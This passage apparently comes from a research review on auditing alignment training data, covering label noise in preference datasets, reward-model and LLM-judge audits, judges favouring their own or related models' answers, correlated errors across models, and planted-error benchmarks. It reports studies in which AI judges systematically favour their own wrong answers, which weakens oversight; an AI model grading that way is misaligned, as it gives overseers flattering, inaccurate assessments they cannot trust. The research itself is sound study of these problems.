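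| Different criteria | Software that reads books aloud: a follow-up question, or a quick recommendation | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds | How to meet people in a new city: two answers that barely help | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful suggestions in both answers | Robbing a neighbour's house: both answers help | 0% | 39% |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both answers | Explaining a pun: neither answer understands it | 4% | 36% |

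In the first example, the label is obviously the wrong way round. The user has been discussing ideas for dates with the assistant, says that board games are a great idea, and asks for other recommendations. The chosen answer opens with "Yes, I'm an expert on board games!" and offers to design a custom game. The rejected answer suggests dancing, a trip to the beach, a hike and cooking together.

Such mistakes were almost absent from the pairs on which reviewers disagreed with one another. Subjective questions, different criteria and different thresholds accounted for 94% of those cases, so an auditor who searched them for swapped labels would mostly find differences in judgment. Pairs where every reward model disagreed with the label were a far better place to look. Of 40 such pairs, 21 were plain mistakes, although human readers had to separate them from the other 19.

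The last column reflects a different problem, which is that Anthropic's crowdworkers had to pick one answer even when both were bad. If both answers explain how to commit a burglary, swapping the label doesn't help. The reviewers agreed about the pairs in this column, so it seems odd that 25% fall under "different criteria". This may be because that category includes pairs whose answers fail in different ways, for example because one is incomplete and the other false, and the original labeller had to decide which fault was worse.

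An auditor who compares only the two final answers in an Anthropic-HH pair will miss any problems in the earlier conversation. The label covers only the final reply, but earlier replies can also be harmful. In the burglary example, the assistant had already suggested picking the lock with a paperclip. Other conversations, such as a casual greeting or a request to guess the user's eye colour, contain little that a model could learn from a label.

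These percentages come from small groups of pairs, and people from the same project decided both whether a label was wrong and why. They called a label a "mistake" when they could argue for the rejected answer. Another team might well draw the line between "mistake" and "different threshold" elsewhere. Yeh and colleagues call for wider research into whether the same six sources appear in other datasets.

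### One reward model, five preference datasets

Djuhera and colleagues used a single grader, the reward model FsfairX, to check five datasets. These were UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2, the Tulu 3 preference mixture, ORPO (44,218 pairs from several open sources) and Code-Preference-Pairs (about 55,000 pairs of working and deliberately broken programs). On every dataset except Code-Preference-Pairs, FsfairX matched only 70–80% of the labels.

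The paper says in places that 20–30% of pairs contradict the correct order, which treats the reward model as the truth. But FsfairX makes mistakes too. It was also one of the eight models in the Anthropic-HH audit, where Yeh and colleagues list its score on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, as 83.6%. If a model is equally accurate on correct and incorrect labels, the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes:

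wrong labels = (disagreement − (1 − accuracy)) / (2 × accuracy − 1)

| Reward model's accuracy | 20% disagreement | 25% disagreement | 30% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65.1% | below 0 | below 0 | below 0 |
| 80% | 0% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| 83.6% | 5.4% | 12.8% | 20.2% |
| 90% | 12.5% | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| 100% | 20% | 25% | 30% |

The first row uses FsfairX's accuracy on the benchmark's hard chat questions. A model with that accuracy would disagree with about 35% of the labels in a dataset with no wrong labels, which is a higher rate than FsfairX had on any of these four datasets. Its accuracy on these datasets is unknown, so the same 25% disagreement rate could mean that many labels are wrong or that almost none are.

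It may be inaccurate to call many of the pairs "wrong". In HelpSteer2, the score gaps between the two answers cluster around zero, so many pairs are close to ties. In UltraFeedback, the two answers sometimes have identical scores, which makes the choice between them arbitrary. Djuhera and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, which is more cautious than their headline claim and lists near-ties and noisy GPT-4 scores among the likely causes of disagreement.

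The four datasets also don't provide four independent results, because the Tulu 3 mixture contains a large part of UltraFeedback and some prompts therefore count twice. A chosen answer can score well and still be rated below the rejected one. ORPO's curators kept only pairs whose chosen answer met a minimum score, yet FsfairX scored the rejected answer higher in at least a fifth of them.

The higher agreement on code may not show that graders can find bugs. The correct label is known because one program in each pair has a planted bug, but the working programs also have explanatory comments, while the broken ones don't mark their bugs. In some pairs, the two programs do the same thing and differ only in their comments. A grader that favors commented code would agree with the labels without finding any bugs. An auditor could check for this by removing the comments from both programs and scoring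 them again.

As a safeguard, the researchers compared FsfairX with another reward model, Skywork, on the Tulu 3 mixture and ORPO. The two models produced broadly similar spreads of reward gaps, although Skywork gave more extreme values in both directions. This shows that the models disagree with a similar number of labels, but not necessarily the same ones. If each model disagrees with 25% of the labels in a dataset, the overlap could be anywhere from 0% to 25% of the dataset, and would be about 6% by chance. An overlap well above 6% would show that the two models respond to something in common, though it could be a shared error.

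The study also combines reward scores with an LLM judge's ratings of the prompts, and finds that chosen answers usually score higher on prompts the judge rated higher. But the reward scores come from FsfairX, a Bradley–Terry model, so they aren't comparable across prompts. Some of the trend may come from differences between the prompts rather than from better answers.

In an exception from the code data, chosen answers to some prompts that the judge rated "very poor" received unusually high rewards. The researchers looked at these records and found that many of the prompts were contradictory or incomplete, but the answers made sensible assumptions and worked anyway. Neither score was clearly wrong, because the judge had rated the prompt and the reward model had rated the answer. Removing every record with a poor prompt would have discarded some useful examples of how to handle one.

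Djuhera and colleagues used their scores to build a new mixture, UltraMix, which includes only pairs where FsfairX prefers the chosen answer. Auditing UltraMix with FsfairX would therefore show 100% agreement, however many errors remained.

### UltraFeedback under different criteria

LLM judges, reward models and people have all graded UltraFeedback, although on different samples. GPT-4 supplied the dataset's labels, so any grader that agrees with them is agreeing with an LLM judge. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) rescored 500 random pairs with two general reward models and one safety score. The table also includes Djuhera and colleagues' figures for people and for FsfairX.

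| Grader | Agreement with UltraFeedback's labels |
|---|---|
| People | 59–68% |
| FsfairX | about 75% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM-8B, overall score | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B, safety score | 45.2% |

The three general reward scores are very close to one another but further from GPT-4's labels than one would like. Training on UltraFeedback doesn't seem to explain the agreement, since Skywork wasn't trained on it and agreed with the labels almost as often as ArmoRM. People agreed with the labels less often than the reward models did. This could be because models share preferences that people don't, or because the human comparisons treated ties differently.

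Skywork disagrees with the label on 135 of 500 pairs and ArmoRM on 127, but these similar totals again don't show which labels are in doubt. If the two models mostly disagree with the label on the same pairs, those pairs would be a good place for people to start reading. An overlap near 34, the number expected by chance, would make the disagreements much less informative.

More surprisingly, agreement is 29 points lower with ArmoRM's safety score than with its overall score. In the two ArmoRM rows, the same model applies different criteria to the same answers. For the same labels, the estimated noise rate would be about 25% using the overall score and about 55% using the safety score.

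*Helpful or Safe?* interprets this as a sign that the labels build in a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. The result is consistent with that, and GPT-4's four criteria for UltraFeedback didn't include safety. But the evidence for an actual conflict is weak. The safety score matched 226 of the 500 labels, only 24 fewer than expected from coin flips, though the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.033).

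Most of those pairs probably have little to do with safety. In the audit by Djuhera and colleagues, a safety classifier rated 95–98% of records in the preference datasets as safe, which would leave 10 to 25 unsafe records among 500. For a pair of harmless answers about cooking, a safety score may reflect length or tone, or may be arbitrary. A stronger test would use prompts where a helpful answer could do harm. People would judge helpfulness and safety separately, and the labels would then be compared with both sets of judgments to see which they match more closely.

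Reading the records also revealed a simpler fault in UltraFeedback. Besides rating each answer on the four criteria, GPT-4 wrote a critique and gave an overall score out of 10. Staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, sorted the records by overall score and read some of the highest-rated ones. They found that some answers with a score of 10 had strongly negative critiques. The maintainers later corrected the scores.

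A reward model's scores might have conflicted with some of the resulting labels, but those labels would have been mixed in with thousands of near-ties and legitimate differences of opinion. The readers could see that the score contradicted its own critique, which pointed to a fault in the data rather than a difference of opinion. They also read the extremes instead of a random sample, which was a good way to find the fault but can't show how common it is.

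### A judge's ratings of instruction data

Instruction data have no labels to dispute, so an audit depends more on ratings of single records. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3-70B rate two large open datasets, Tulu 3's instruction data (about 940,000 records) and SmolTalk (about 1.1 million). The judge rated more than 80% of the prompts as good or excellent and about 10% as poor or very poor, which is roughly 200,000 records across the two datasets.

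These ratings cover the prompts and give little evidence of whether the answers are correct, so a dataset of clear questions and wrong answers would score very well on prompt quality. In *Self-Instruct*, valid instructions often came with unacceptable outputs.

The researchers also report that fewer than 3% of the annotations failed, meaning that more than 97% of the records received a usable rating. They achieved this by adding worked examples to the judge's instructions and using software that could handle badly formatted replies. The failure rate doesn't measure accuracy, because a judge that rated every prompt excellent would have no failures.

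The later audit of preference data used the same judge to rate prompt quality and difficulty, and cites this earlier work as evidence that the judge is reliable. A low failure rate alone can't show that. It would also be necessary to compare the judge's ratings with people's ratings of a random sample of the prompts.

A judge's ratings can also depend on how much of each record it is given. The rating tool, Magpie, originally rated only the first exchange of a conversation. Djuhera and colleagues extended it to cover the whole conversation, which matters for SmolTalk because about 70% of its records have more than one exchange, compared with 5% in Tulu 3's instruction data. Many of the longer conversations began with an unclear request but still received high ratings for their answers, often because the user clarified the request later. A judge given only the first exchange could have wrongly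 flagged these conversations.

The ratings of the answers are harder to use. Conversations with several exchanges received a score from 0 to 5, while single exchanges received a reward on an open-ended scale. Since one dataset consists mostly of long conversations and the other almost entirely of single exchanges, the scores can't show which dataset has better answers. Among single exchanges, clearer prompts went with higher rewards, but the earlier caution about comparing rewards across prompts applies here.

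Part of SmolTalk comes from Magpie-Ultra, a collection of conversations generated with the Magpie method, and the audit's rating scheme also comes from Magpie. If the method and the rating scheme favor the same kind of prompt, some of SmolTalk's high ratings may reflect that overlap rather than quality.

### What a published noise rate counts

Papers on robust training often quote a general noise rate for preference data. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *RE-PO*, citing earlier work, that often 20% to 40% of pairs may be "corrupted or inconsistent". This range may include labels that aren't wrong, because inconsistent labels may only show that people want different answers.

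The range is familiar. Raw agreement between labellers in the studies of human consistency ran from about 62% to 81%, which leaves disagreement of 19% to 38%. Even if every pair had one right answer, this would overstate the share of wrong labels. Suppose two people each make mistakes at rate e, independently of each other. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreement = 2e(1 − e)

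Disagreement of 20% then corresponds to an error rate of about 11%, and disagreement of 40% to about 28%. If some of the disagreement is a matter of taste, the error rate is lower. But mistakes that both people make don't show up as disagreement, so the error rate can also be higher than these estimates.

Another kind of noise estimate comes from the model in training. Like Huang and colleagues, Cao and colleagues estimate each annotator's reliability, here the probability η of a correct label, but they use the model's current view of the answers to do it. If the model currently gives a probability p that the chosen answer is better, the method's confidence in the label is:

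confidence = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

If an annotator has a reliability of 0.8 and the model gives the chosen answer a 30% chance of being better, confidence in the label is 63%, because the annotator's reliability outweighs the model's estimate. If the model gives it only a 10% chance, confidence drops to 31%, and the method mostly trains the model to prefer the rejected answer. The method then sets the annotator's reliability to the average confidence in their labels and repeats the two steps.

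This method estimates reliability without anyone checking a label, but the result depends on the model. The paper proves that the method can recover an annotator's true reliability if the model's probabilities match people's real preferences. In practice, the model learns those preferences from the same labels. If annotators consistently favour long answers, the model can learn to favour them too. Their labels will then look reliable, and an annotator who correctly picks the short answer may look careless.

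A disagreement rate is much more useful when people also read random samples of both the disputed and the undisputed pairs and weight the results. Reading 100 pairs from each group is only slightly more reading than the three reviewers did for Anthropic-HH.

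## Experiments on models grading text that models wrote

A grader can't find errors it shares with the data. Suppose 10% of records are flawed, and an auditor assumes that a judge has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90, as in the running example. If the judge makes many of the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answers, its sensitivity on this dataset might be only 0.20. It would then flag 2% of the records correctly and 9% wrongly. The Rogan–Gladen correction would turn that 11% into an estimated flaw rate of 2%, a fifth of the true rate.

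A check is circular if it depends on the same models or labels as the data. This can happen in four ways:

- The judge wrote the text.
- The judge is related to the model that wrote the text, for example as another version of it.
- The judge and the writer are unrelated but make the same mistakes.
- A reward model learned from the labels it is checking.

### Judges that grade their own answers

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. They distinguished this self-preference from self-recognition, a model's ability to tell which text is its own. A model can have one without the other, and neither requires a sense of self.

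A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, rather than because it is biased. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested these two explanations using maths, factual and coding questions with checkable answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. Models that did better on the tasks tended to be more accurate judges (correlations of 0.71 to 0.90) and to favour their own answers more (0.77 to 0.82). When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own maths answer and only one of the two answers was correct, its own was correct 96.6% of the time.

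That figure is weaker evidence of reliable judging than it seems. When Qwen's answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen still picked its own 86% of the time in maths and 73% on factual questions. The two maths figures imply that Qwen's answer was the correct one in about 96% of the maths pairs where only one answer was right, so a judge that always picked its own answer would have scored about 96%, almost the same as Qwen.

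The 86% matters more for an audit because, if Qwen had written a dataset's chosen answers, it would have detected at most 14% of the errors in pairs like these. Larger models made fewer mistakes but were generally more likely to favor their own answers when those were wrong.

A judge may prefer its own wrong answers for some reason other than having written them. If its own answer to a problem would be 12, it will probably pick any solution that arrives at 12, whoever wrote it. Chen and colleagues' measure doesn't separate this effect from favouritism. Separating them would require showing the judge the same wrong answer from another model. If the effect is the main cause, replacing the judge helps only if the new one doesn't make the same mistake.

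Reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, and models trained to reason at length showed the least. The improvement was larger in maths and coding than on factual questions, perhaps because reasoning can expose a faulty step but can't supply a missing fact. Asking for the scores first, as Yeh and Li do, loses this benefit.

There is good evidence that, on questions with a right answer, much of a judge's preference for its own answers is due to those answers being better. The evidence is weaker for advice and creative writing, which have no answer key. Even where this explanation holds, it doesn't help an auditor find the cases where the judge's own answer was wrong.

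### Judges related to the writer

Using a different model as the judge doesn't remove the problem if the judge is related to the model being graded. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They trained small "student" models on each set of answers, then had the three large models compare the students' answers to new questions. Judges often favoured the student trained on their own answers.

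The study's leakage score measures how much better a student does with its teacher as the judge. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score averages this excess over both students. These are the results for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral-7B as the student:

| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the training text | Leakage score |
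|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's text (new prompts) | 22.3% |
| The same, with the original prompts | 19.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same company but an older series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

The second and third rows show that the bias is almost as strong when a student writes the training text for another student. An auditor who knows only that a small open model wrote a dataset can't rule out leakage from the larger model that the small one learned from.

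The last row probably makes older judges look less biased than they are. They are weaker, and a judge that chooses more randomly gives both students a win rate near 50%, which lowers the score whether or not the judge is biased. A score near zero can also hide a bias that two judges share. The pair of GPT-4o and Llama scored −0.1% and 1.7% with the two main students, which could mean that neither judge was biased or that both favored the same style. All the large scores in the main experiment, from 16.4% to 27.9%, involved Gemini.

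Style accounts for part of the bias. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the GPT–Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges were no better than chance at recognising their students' text, but a small classifier told the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Asking a judge whether a text looks familiar is therefore a poor test for leakage.

Training on a model's text seems to cause more bias than training on its labels. The bias score was 23.6% when the student imitated a large model's answers, but 5.2% when the student wrote the answers itself and learned through DPO from the large model's choices between them. This suggests being especially careful with instruction data written by the judge or a related model. However, the experiment measured bias toward trained students. An auditor's judge reads the original text, where the model's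 style is stronger than in a student's imitation, so the bias could be stronger too.

On this evidence, GPT-4o is a better choice of judge for Anthropic-HH, whose answers came from Anthropic's models, than for UltraFeedback or the Tulu 3 mixture, whose labels came mostly from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Leakage can also distort a benchmark that uses the same judge to clean the data and score the models trained on it.

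### Unrelated models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Sharing a developer raised these rates by only 2 and 7 percentage points, respectively. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed, although neither company had announced a connection. A different company name is therefore weak evidence that a judge will make different mistakes.

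Kim and colleagues then used some models' answers as the answer key for grading the others. These judges overrated less accurate models, because a wrong answer that matched the judge's own counted as correct. They also underrated models more accurate than themselves, whose correct answers were marked wrong when they differed from the judge's.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to a real audit in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers measured how similar each judge was to each model on multiple-choice versions of the same 8,707 questions. Their measure works like kappa, but it uses the probability each model gives each option and adjusts for the two models' accuracy.

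All nine judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves. This was partly justified, because the more similar models were often more accurate. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations between similarity and score were still 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama had done better on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. Proving that similarity raises scores would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

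They also sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Consistent with this, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Better judges still make fewer mistakes overall, so this isn't a reason to choose a weak one. But their remaining mistakes are more likely to match those in data written by other strong models. The size of the effect in alignment data is uncertain, because a multiple-choice question can have one plausible wrong option that many models pick, whereas an open-ended answer can go wrong in many ways.

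### Reward models that learned from the audited data

The eight reward models in the Anthropic-HH audit were trained on much of the same data. The first version of *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) describes the models as independently trained but also lists their training datasets.

| Reward model | Trained on Anthropic-HH | Trained on UltraFeedback | RewardBench score |
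|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Yes | Yes | 89.0 |
| pair-preference-model-LLaMA3-8B | Yes | Yes | 85.7 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | Yes | Yes | 83.6 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | Not listed | Yes | 81.6 |
| Starling-RM-34B | Not listed | Not listed | 81.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Yes | Yes | 79.3 |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT-GSHF | No data listed | No data listed | 78.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Unified-Feedback | Yes | Yes | 76.9 |

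Mistral-RM-for-RAFT-GSHF may also have been trained on Anthropic-HH. It had the second-lowest RewardBench score, but its preferences matched Anthropic-HH's labels more often than those of any other model.

FsfairX, the main grader in Djuhera and colleagues' audit, also trained on SHP (another preference dataset) and a set of human choices between summaries. Its overlap with the five datasets in that audit is as follows:

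| Audited dataset | Overlap with FsfairX's training data |
|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Direct |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Indirect, since it contains a large part of UltraFeedback |
| ORPO | Possible, since it combines several open sources |
| HelpSteer2 | None listed |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | None listed |

A reward model trained on some of the data it audits tends to miss errors, because training pushes it toward the dataset's labels. The risk is greatest for errors that follow a pattern, such as a consistent preference for confident answers over correct ones, because these are easier to learn than randomly swapped labels.

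The effect may be small in UltraFeedback, because Skywork agreed with the labels about as often as models trained on them did. But Skywork is also newer and stronger, so a cleaner test would train the same reward model twice, with and without the audited dataset, and compare which labels each version's scores contradict.

Shared training data can also cause false alarms. Six of the eight models on the Anthropic-HH committee were trained on UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4. When they all reject a crowdworker's choice, their agreement may partly reflect GPT-4's preferences.

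### Why a large panel adds little

A common way to make a check more reliable is to have several judges vote. This works well if their errors are independent. If the errors are correlated, a formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes the panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If k judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured ρ for nine models from seven families. In the main task, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

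| Task | Judges | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, MNLI (Kohli) | 9 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI (Kohli) | 9 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing an explanation, AlphaNLI (Kohli) | 9 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Kohli also tested the panel on preference pairs from RewardBench and again found about two effective votes. Sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but majority voting couldn't identify which model was right.

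Comparing panels with the best judge is a little unfair, because an auditor needs correct answers to know which judge is best. The nine judges in the first row averaged about 67.5% accuracy, so the panel did 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts outperformed every individual judge, even though the 21 were worth only about 2.6 votes. Using a panel is therefore a reasonable way to reduce the risk of choosing a poor judge.

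The greater danger is reading too much into a unanimous vote. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer for 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of these. Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Some of these wrong answers may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But in the Anthropic-HH audit, too, people confirmed only about half of the unanimous objections as plain labelling mistakes.

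Asking the same model repeatedly adds even less. Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes from Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. Five votes are therefore equivalent to about 1.0 independent vote from Qwen3 and 1.3 or 1.4 from MiniMax. The smallest Qwen3 judge had an accuracy on LLMBar of 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. The gain from one vote to five is about eight of the 419 pairs and may be noise. This judge was right less than half the time, so five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 0.43.

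### What 32 judges are worth in human labels

Effective votes compare judges with one another, whereas *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compares a panel of judges with people. For each item, it compares the share of judges choosing each label with the share among 100 people. It then calculates how many randomly drawn human labels per item would match the 100 people's shares as closely as the panel does. It also makes a separate comparison based on how varied the judges' deviations from the human labels are.

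| Task | Human labels with the same error | Human labels with the same diversity |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| SNLI | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| AlphaNLI | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| Toxic comments (a different panel) | 1.5 | 2.8 |

The first column is more useful for estimating what people think, because judges can disagree in many ways and still be wrong on average. Adding judges would hardly help. The researchers project that even an unlimited panel would be worth only 2.4 to 4.0 human labels on the first three tasks.

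Choosing judges that complement one another works better than adding more judges. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two with individually less accurate ones. This raised the panel's diversity by 25–56% and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains may shrink on new data.

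None of these figures came from preference data, where the human-equivalent size could be different. A panel of models can also judge every record in a dataset of a million, which people usually can't, so the figures don't show that reading a few hundred records is just as good. But for any one record, 32 matching verdicts from models deserve far less confidence than 32 matching verdicts from independent people.

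### Human reviewers who use models

Human labels meant to correct the judge can also introduce circularity, because the people who write them may use language models. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33–46% of crowd workers used a language model when asked to summarise scientific abstracts. Their follow-up study with other researchers put the rate at about 30% on a similar task. Asking workers not to use models and making it harder to copy text cut that rate by about half.

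Writing a summary takes more effort than choosing between two answers, so annotators may use models less often for labelling. But models have since become better and much more widely used. Labels in Anthropic-HH predate ChatGPT, so the risk mainly concerns newer datasets and audits. HelpSteer3-Preference's ban on language models was a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show how many annotators complied.

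A judge can look more accurate than it is even if reviewers copy only some of its verdicts. Suppose the judge is wrong on 20% of records, and reviewers copy its verdict on 30% of them but label the rest correctly. The judge will seem to be wrong on only 14%. A correction based on these labels will be 30% too small, and a larger sample won't fix that. If reviewers use a different model, the effect depends on how many errors that model shares with the judge.

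An auditor can reduce this risk by paying reviewers for enough time, having them work where they can't easily paste text into a chatbot, and asking for a short reason specific to each record. Reviewers should also check facts against a primary source, because a search engine's AI summary can reintroduce a model's mistake.

### How well the remedies work

Using a judge from another model family helps, but only partly. *SynthAVE* found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula above, three judges would be worth about 1.5 independent votes if they shared a family and 1.8 if they came from three. The preference-leakage results also favour more distantly related models, though using weaker judges may explain part of that improvement. Neither result shows that unrelated judges are independent, and strong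 models' mistakes are becoming more similar, so changing families may help less over time.

A reference answer gives the judge something besides its own solution to compare a response with. In the MT-Bench paper, GPT-4 misjudged 14 of 20 maths comparisons with the standard instructions but only 3 of 20 when it also had a reference answer. This is a small test of an old model, and GPT-4 had written the reference itself. Solving the problem separately clearly helped, but it couldn't correct a mistake that GPT-4 made both when solving and when judging. A reference is independent of the judge's mistakes only if it comes from another source, such as a textbook, a calculation or a program's test results. Much open-ended alignment data has no such reference.

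Human calibration is the remedy with the strongest support. Li, Sun and colleagues tested several remedies on human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's text. They took the rate at which GPT-4 wrongly preferred that model's answer and subtracted the rate at which it wrongly preferred the other answer. Each rate was a percentage of the pairs in which that mistake was possible.

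| Remedy | Excess errors in favour of the relative |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 points |
| Instructions to the judge | 18.3 |
| Paraphrasing the answers | 18.7 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Adjustment using a held-out set | 7.3 |

Paraphrasing didn't help here, although removing style had reduced leakage in the earlier test. Adjusting the judge's output with a held-out set removed more than half of the bias, but not all of it. The researchers call these results preliminary.

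For estimating a flaw rate, the statistical argument for calibrating the judge on the same dataset is stronger than the evidence from this experiment alone. Prediction-powered inference doesn't require the judge to be independent of the data, because it measures the judge's errors on a random sample of the same dataset. In the example that opened this section, 200 randomly chosen records would include about 20 flawed ones. If people recognised all 20, they would see that the judge had flagged only about four of them. Calibration on a different dataset could have missed this.

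## Experiments with planted and hidden errors

A random sample from a fairly clean dataset contains few flawed records, so it gives a poor estimate of the share of flaws a judge catches. If 5% of records are flawed, a random sample of 200 contains about ten. A judge that flags six of those ten could have a sensitivity anywhere from 31% to 83%. Researchers get more flawed records to test on by collecting errors that somebody has already corrected, or by damaging good answers on purpose. But errors made for a test may be easier to spot than real ones.

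### Known errors in instruction data

Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *DONKII*, used both approaches. They attached error annotations to parts of three instruction datasets and sorted the errors they found into six types:

- Incorrect output, such as a three-letter abbreviation when the instruction asks for two letters.
- Factual and arithmetical errors. One answer gives the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 as 6.4, when it is 6.8.
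- Underspecified input, such as a request to average some numbers that leaves out the numbers.
- The wrong medium, such as asking a text-only model to identify a bird from a picture.
- Noise, such as an output that repeats the instruction.
- Broken formatting, such as missing spaces.

They tested four detection methods, but no judges or reward models. All four use the probability that a model gives each token of the recorded answer while it trains on the dataset. Low probabilities are a sign of a possible error. One method computes the average, another the perplexity (which gives very improbable tokens more weight), a third the single lowest value, and the fourth the margin between each token and its most likely alternative.

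The table shows average precision, which measures how well a method ranks flawed records above sound ones. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random ranking scores about the percentage of test records that are flawed. The average probability scored highest on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Source of the errors | Random ranking | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3-Donkii | Planted by the researchers | 50.0% | 84.3% |
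| SNI-Donkii | Corrected during peer review | 34.9% | 48.1% |
| ADC-Donkii | Found in Alpaca, a model-written dataset | 45.1% | 55.4% |

The gain over a random ranking was 34 points for planted errors but only 10 to 13 for natural ones. Some of the planted errors were crude, such as an empty output, so a check that does well on planted errors may do much worse on real data. In ADC-Donkii, the method found incorrect outputs, factual errors and underspecified inputs fairly well, although there were only 13 or 14 of each. It did barely better than chance on noise, the most common type of error.

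In SNI-Donkii, errors often affected a whole task, for example when somebody had reversed every yes/no label. Ranking tasks by the median score of their records gave a best average precision of 69.3%, compared with 48.1% for ranking single records. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that some errors are easier to find in groups.

The annotations also show how hard it is to check instruction data by hand. Three experts looked at each candidate error and then discussed it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that the experts sometimes missed crucial details and changed their verdicts during the discussion, but they don't report how often this happened.

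### Damaged answers and LLM judges

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, tested judges directly with a benchmark called FBI. GPT-4 Turbo answered 500 prompts and then altered its answers, for instance by changing a date, ignoring a requested format or using the wrong formula. The benchmark has 1,884 answers with a planted fault, in 22 categories, and 516 with a harmless change such as a paraphrase. These are the results with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge:

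| Judging method | Long-form faults missed | Factual faults missed | Instruction faults missed | Reasoning faults missed | False alarms on harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with an explanation | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 29% |
| Score with a rubric | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% | 4% |
| Choice between the two answers, with criteria and rules | 64% | 42% | 61% | 32% | 28% |
| Score with the original answer as a reference | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 37% |

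With a rubric, the judge was less sensitive to factual faults than with simple instructions, but better at telling them from harmless changes. With simple instructions, it changed its score for 46% of answers with a factual fault and 29% of answers with a harmless change, a difference of 17 points. With a rubric, the figures were 27% and 4%, a difference of 23 points. The figures in the last column are therefore a reason to doubt Doddapaneni and colleagues' conclusion that simple instructions worked better than rubrics for scoring single answers. On long-form writing, simple instructions kept a small advantage (14 points against 11).

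Giving judges a reference answer helped a great deal, but here the reference was the undamaged original, which an auditor rarely has. It also didn't help every judge. Llama 3 70B missed only 1–5% of the faults when it had a reference, but it penalised almost everything, giving full marks to just 13% of the harmless versions.

These judges are old, but *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on newer ones. The models Qwen 3.8 Max and Kimi K3 each produced a set of damaged items, and the ranges below show the results for the two sets.

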